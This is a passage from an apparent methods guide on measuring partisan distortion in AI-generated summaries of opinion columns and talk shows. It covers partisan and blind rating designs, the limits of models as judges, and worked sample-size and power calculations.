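A single overall score would hide disagreements about what counts as a faithful summary. Huang and colleagues used one measure that rewards neutral sentences and another that rewards keeping the source's sentiment toward the people it mentions. A summary of a monologue that attacks the mayor in almost every sentence can't do well on both. Averaging the two scores would give both a faithful summary and a bland one a middling result.

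The results should list stance and emotion in separate rows because a news digest can reasonably leave out a writer's anger but not the accusation behind it. They should give the distortion rate for each political side as well as the difference between the two. A product that softens 60% of left-wing columns and 60% of right-wing columns would show no difference, even though it distorts most of them.

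In debates and panel shows, a speaker's political side can correlate with other causes of distortion. If conservatives spoke in the middle of most debates, a model that underrepresents middle speakers would seem biased against conservatives. Cunningham and colleagues controlled for speaking order when they compared parties in the European Parliament, and an evaluation of talk shows should do the same.

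### Step 5: Ask people from both camps

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed that large numbers of partisans can judge political slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans rate the answers, as Harrison explains in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments, or about 18 each. The raters compared answers head to head without knowing which models had written them.

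Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. The main benefit of including both parties is that a slant is hard to dismiss when the side it favors also sees it.

Westwood and colleagues asked people whether a model's answer had a slant. A test of summaries needs a different question, because a faithful summary of a right-wing column should sound right-wing. Raters need to read the source too and say whether the summary makes the author's case more weakly, equally strongly or more strongly. In the original study, people preferred answers from models instructed to be neutral, and those answers more often contained words such as "balance" and "complex". In a summary of a partisan monologue, such words could be signs that the model added balance the source didn't have.

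Lee and colleagues instead used only raters from outside the US who considered themselves unbiased toward American parties. These raters have less reason to favor one side, but they may miss coded insults and references that an American partisan would recognize, which is a serious drawback when the material is inflammatory.

People on the author's side should also judge whether the summary is fair. Anthropic similarly wants Claude's answers to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. For the monologue, the evaluator could ask the host's regular listeners whether he would accept the summary as a fair account of what he said.

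The host's supporters can be too forgiving. Some might like a summary in which he "questions the mayor's openness" because it makes him sound more reasonable. Opponents would be quicker to notice that it hides an accusation, but they might also approve of a summary that exaggerates his anger. If the two groups disagree, the evaluator should go back to the source's exact words. Another group could read only the summary and answer factual questions, such as whether the host accuses the mayor of lying. This would measure what the summary conveys without asking anyone whether it is fair.

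Language models shouldn't stand in for partisan readers. When Feroz and Kunst used six models to simulate readers, three wrongly predicted that liberals would react against the reframed headlines. Models can still do much of the routine scoring if people check enough of it. Agreement between models isn't enough to show that the scores are right. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of its even-handedness ratings, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Models may agree more often than people because they miss the same things.

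OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. Such sessions can reveal kinds of distortion that researchers hadn't considered, but measuring how common those distortions are requires blind ratings of a proper sample.

### How many texts the evaluation needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to be able to detect a difference like the one in the browser audit, where summaries softened about 33% of articles critical of Democrats and 23% of those critical of Republicans. The usual requirements are a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The second figure is called power. The number of texts needed on each side is approximately

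n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two softening rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.33 and 0.23, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2211 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 312

So the evaluator needs about 310 texts a side, or 620 in total. Smaller differences require many more:

| Softening rates | Texts needed on each side |
|---|---|
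| 43% and 23% | 83 |
| 33% and 23% | 312 |
| 28% and 23% | 1,188 |

The source texts must take a stance that a summary could soften. Only about 15.5% of the articles in the browser audit were critical of Democrats, so an evaluator would need to sample about 2,000 articles at random from a similar pool to find 310 that were. Choosing opinion columns and talk shows is much more efficient.

Labeling errors further increase the number of texts needed. Suppose a judge correctly labels 85% of softened summaries and 85% of the others. True softening rates of 33% and 23% would then appear as 38.1% and 31.1%. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, and the evaluator needs about 720 texts per side to detect it. Paying for better judges may therefore cost less than collecting more texts.

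Texts from the same outlet also tend to resemble one another, so 310 columns from one newspaper provide less information than 310 from many. A common correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of texts per outlet and r measures how alike their results are. If m is 20 and r is 0.02, the multiplier is 1.38, and each side needs about 430 texts from 22 outlets. Xia and colleagues accounted for this similarity in their statistical models.

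Testing pairs of texts that differ only in the party they criticize reduces the sample needed, because each text is compared directly with its counterpart. Suppose a product softens only the version critical of Democrats in 15% of pairs, only the version critical of Republicans in 5%, and treats both versions alike in the rest. About 155 pairs are enough to detect that 10-point difference.

The evaluator should also choose the main comparison in advance. With seven independent measures and a 5% false-alarm risk on each, there is a 30% chance that at least one will show a difference between left and right by luck.

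Human ratings would probably be the largest expense. With 620 sources, three products and one human summary of each source, there are 2,480 summaries to judge. Three raters from each camp would make 14,880 judgments, less than a tenth of the number Westwood and colleagues collected. But these raters would have to read whole columns or transcripts, so each could judge fewer summaries. If each person judged five instead of 18, the evaluation would need nearly 3,000 people.
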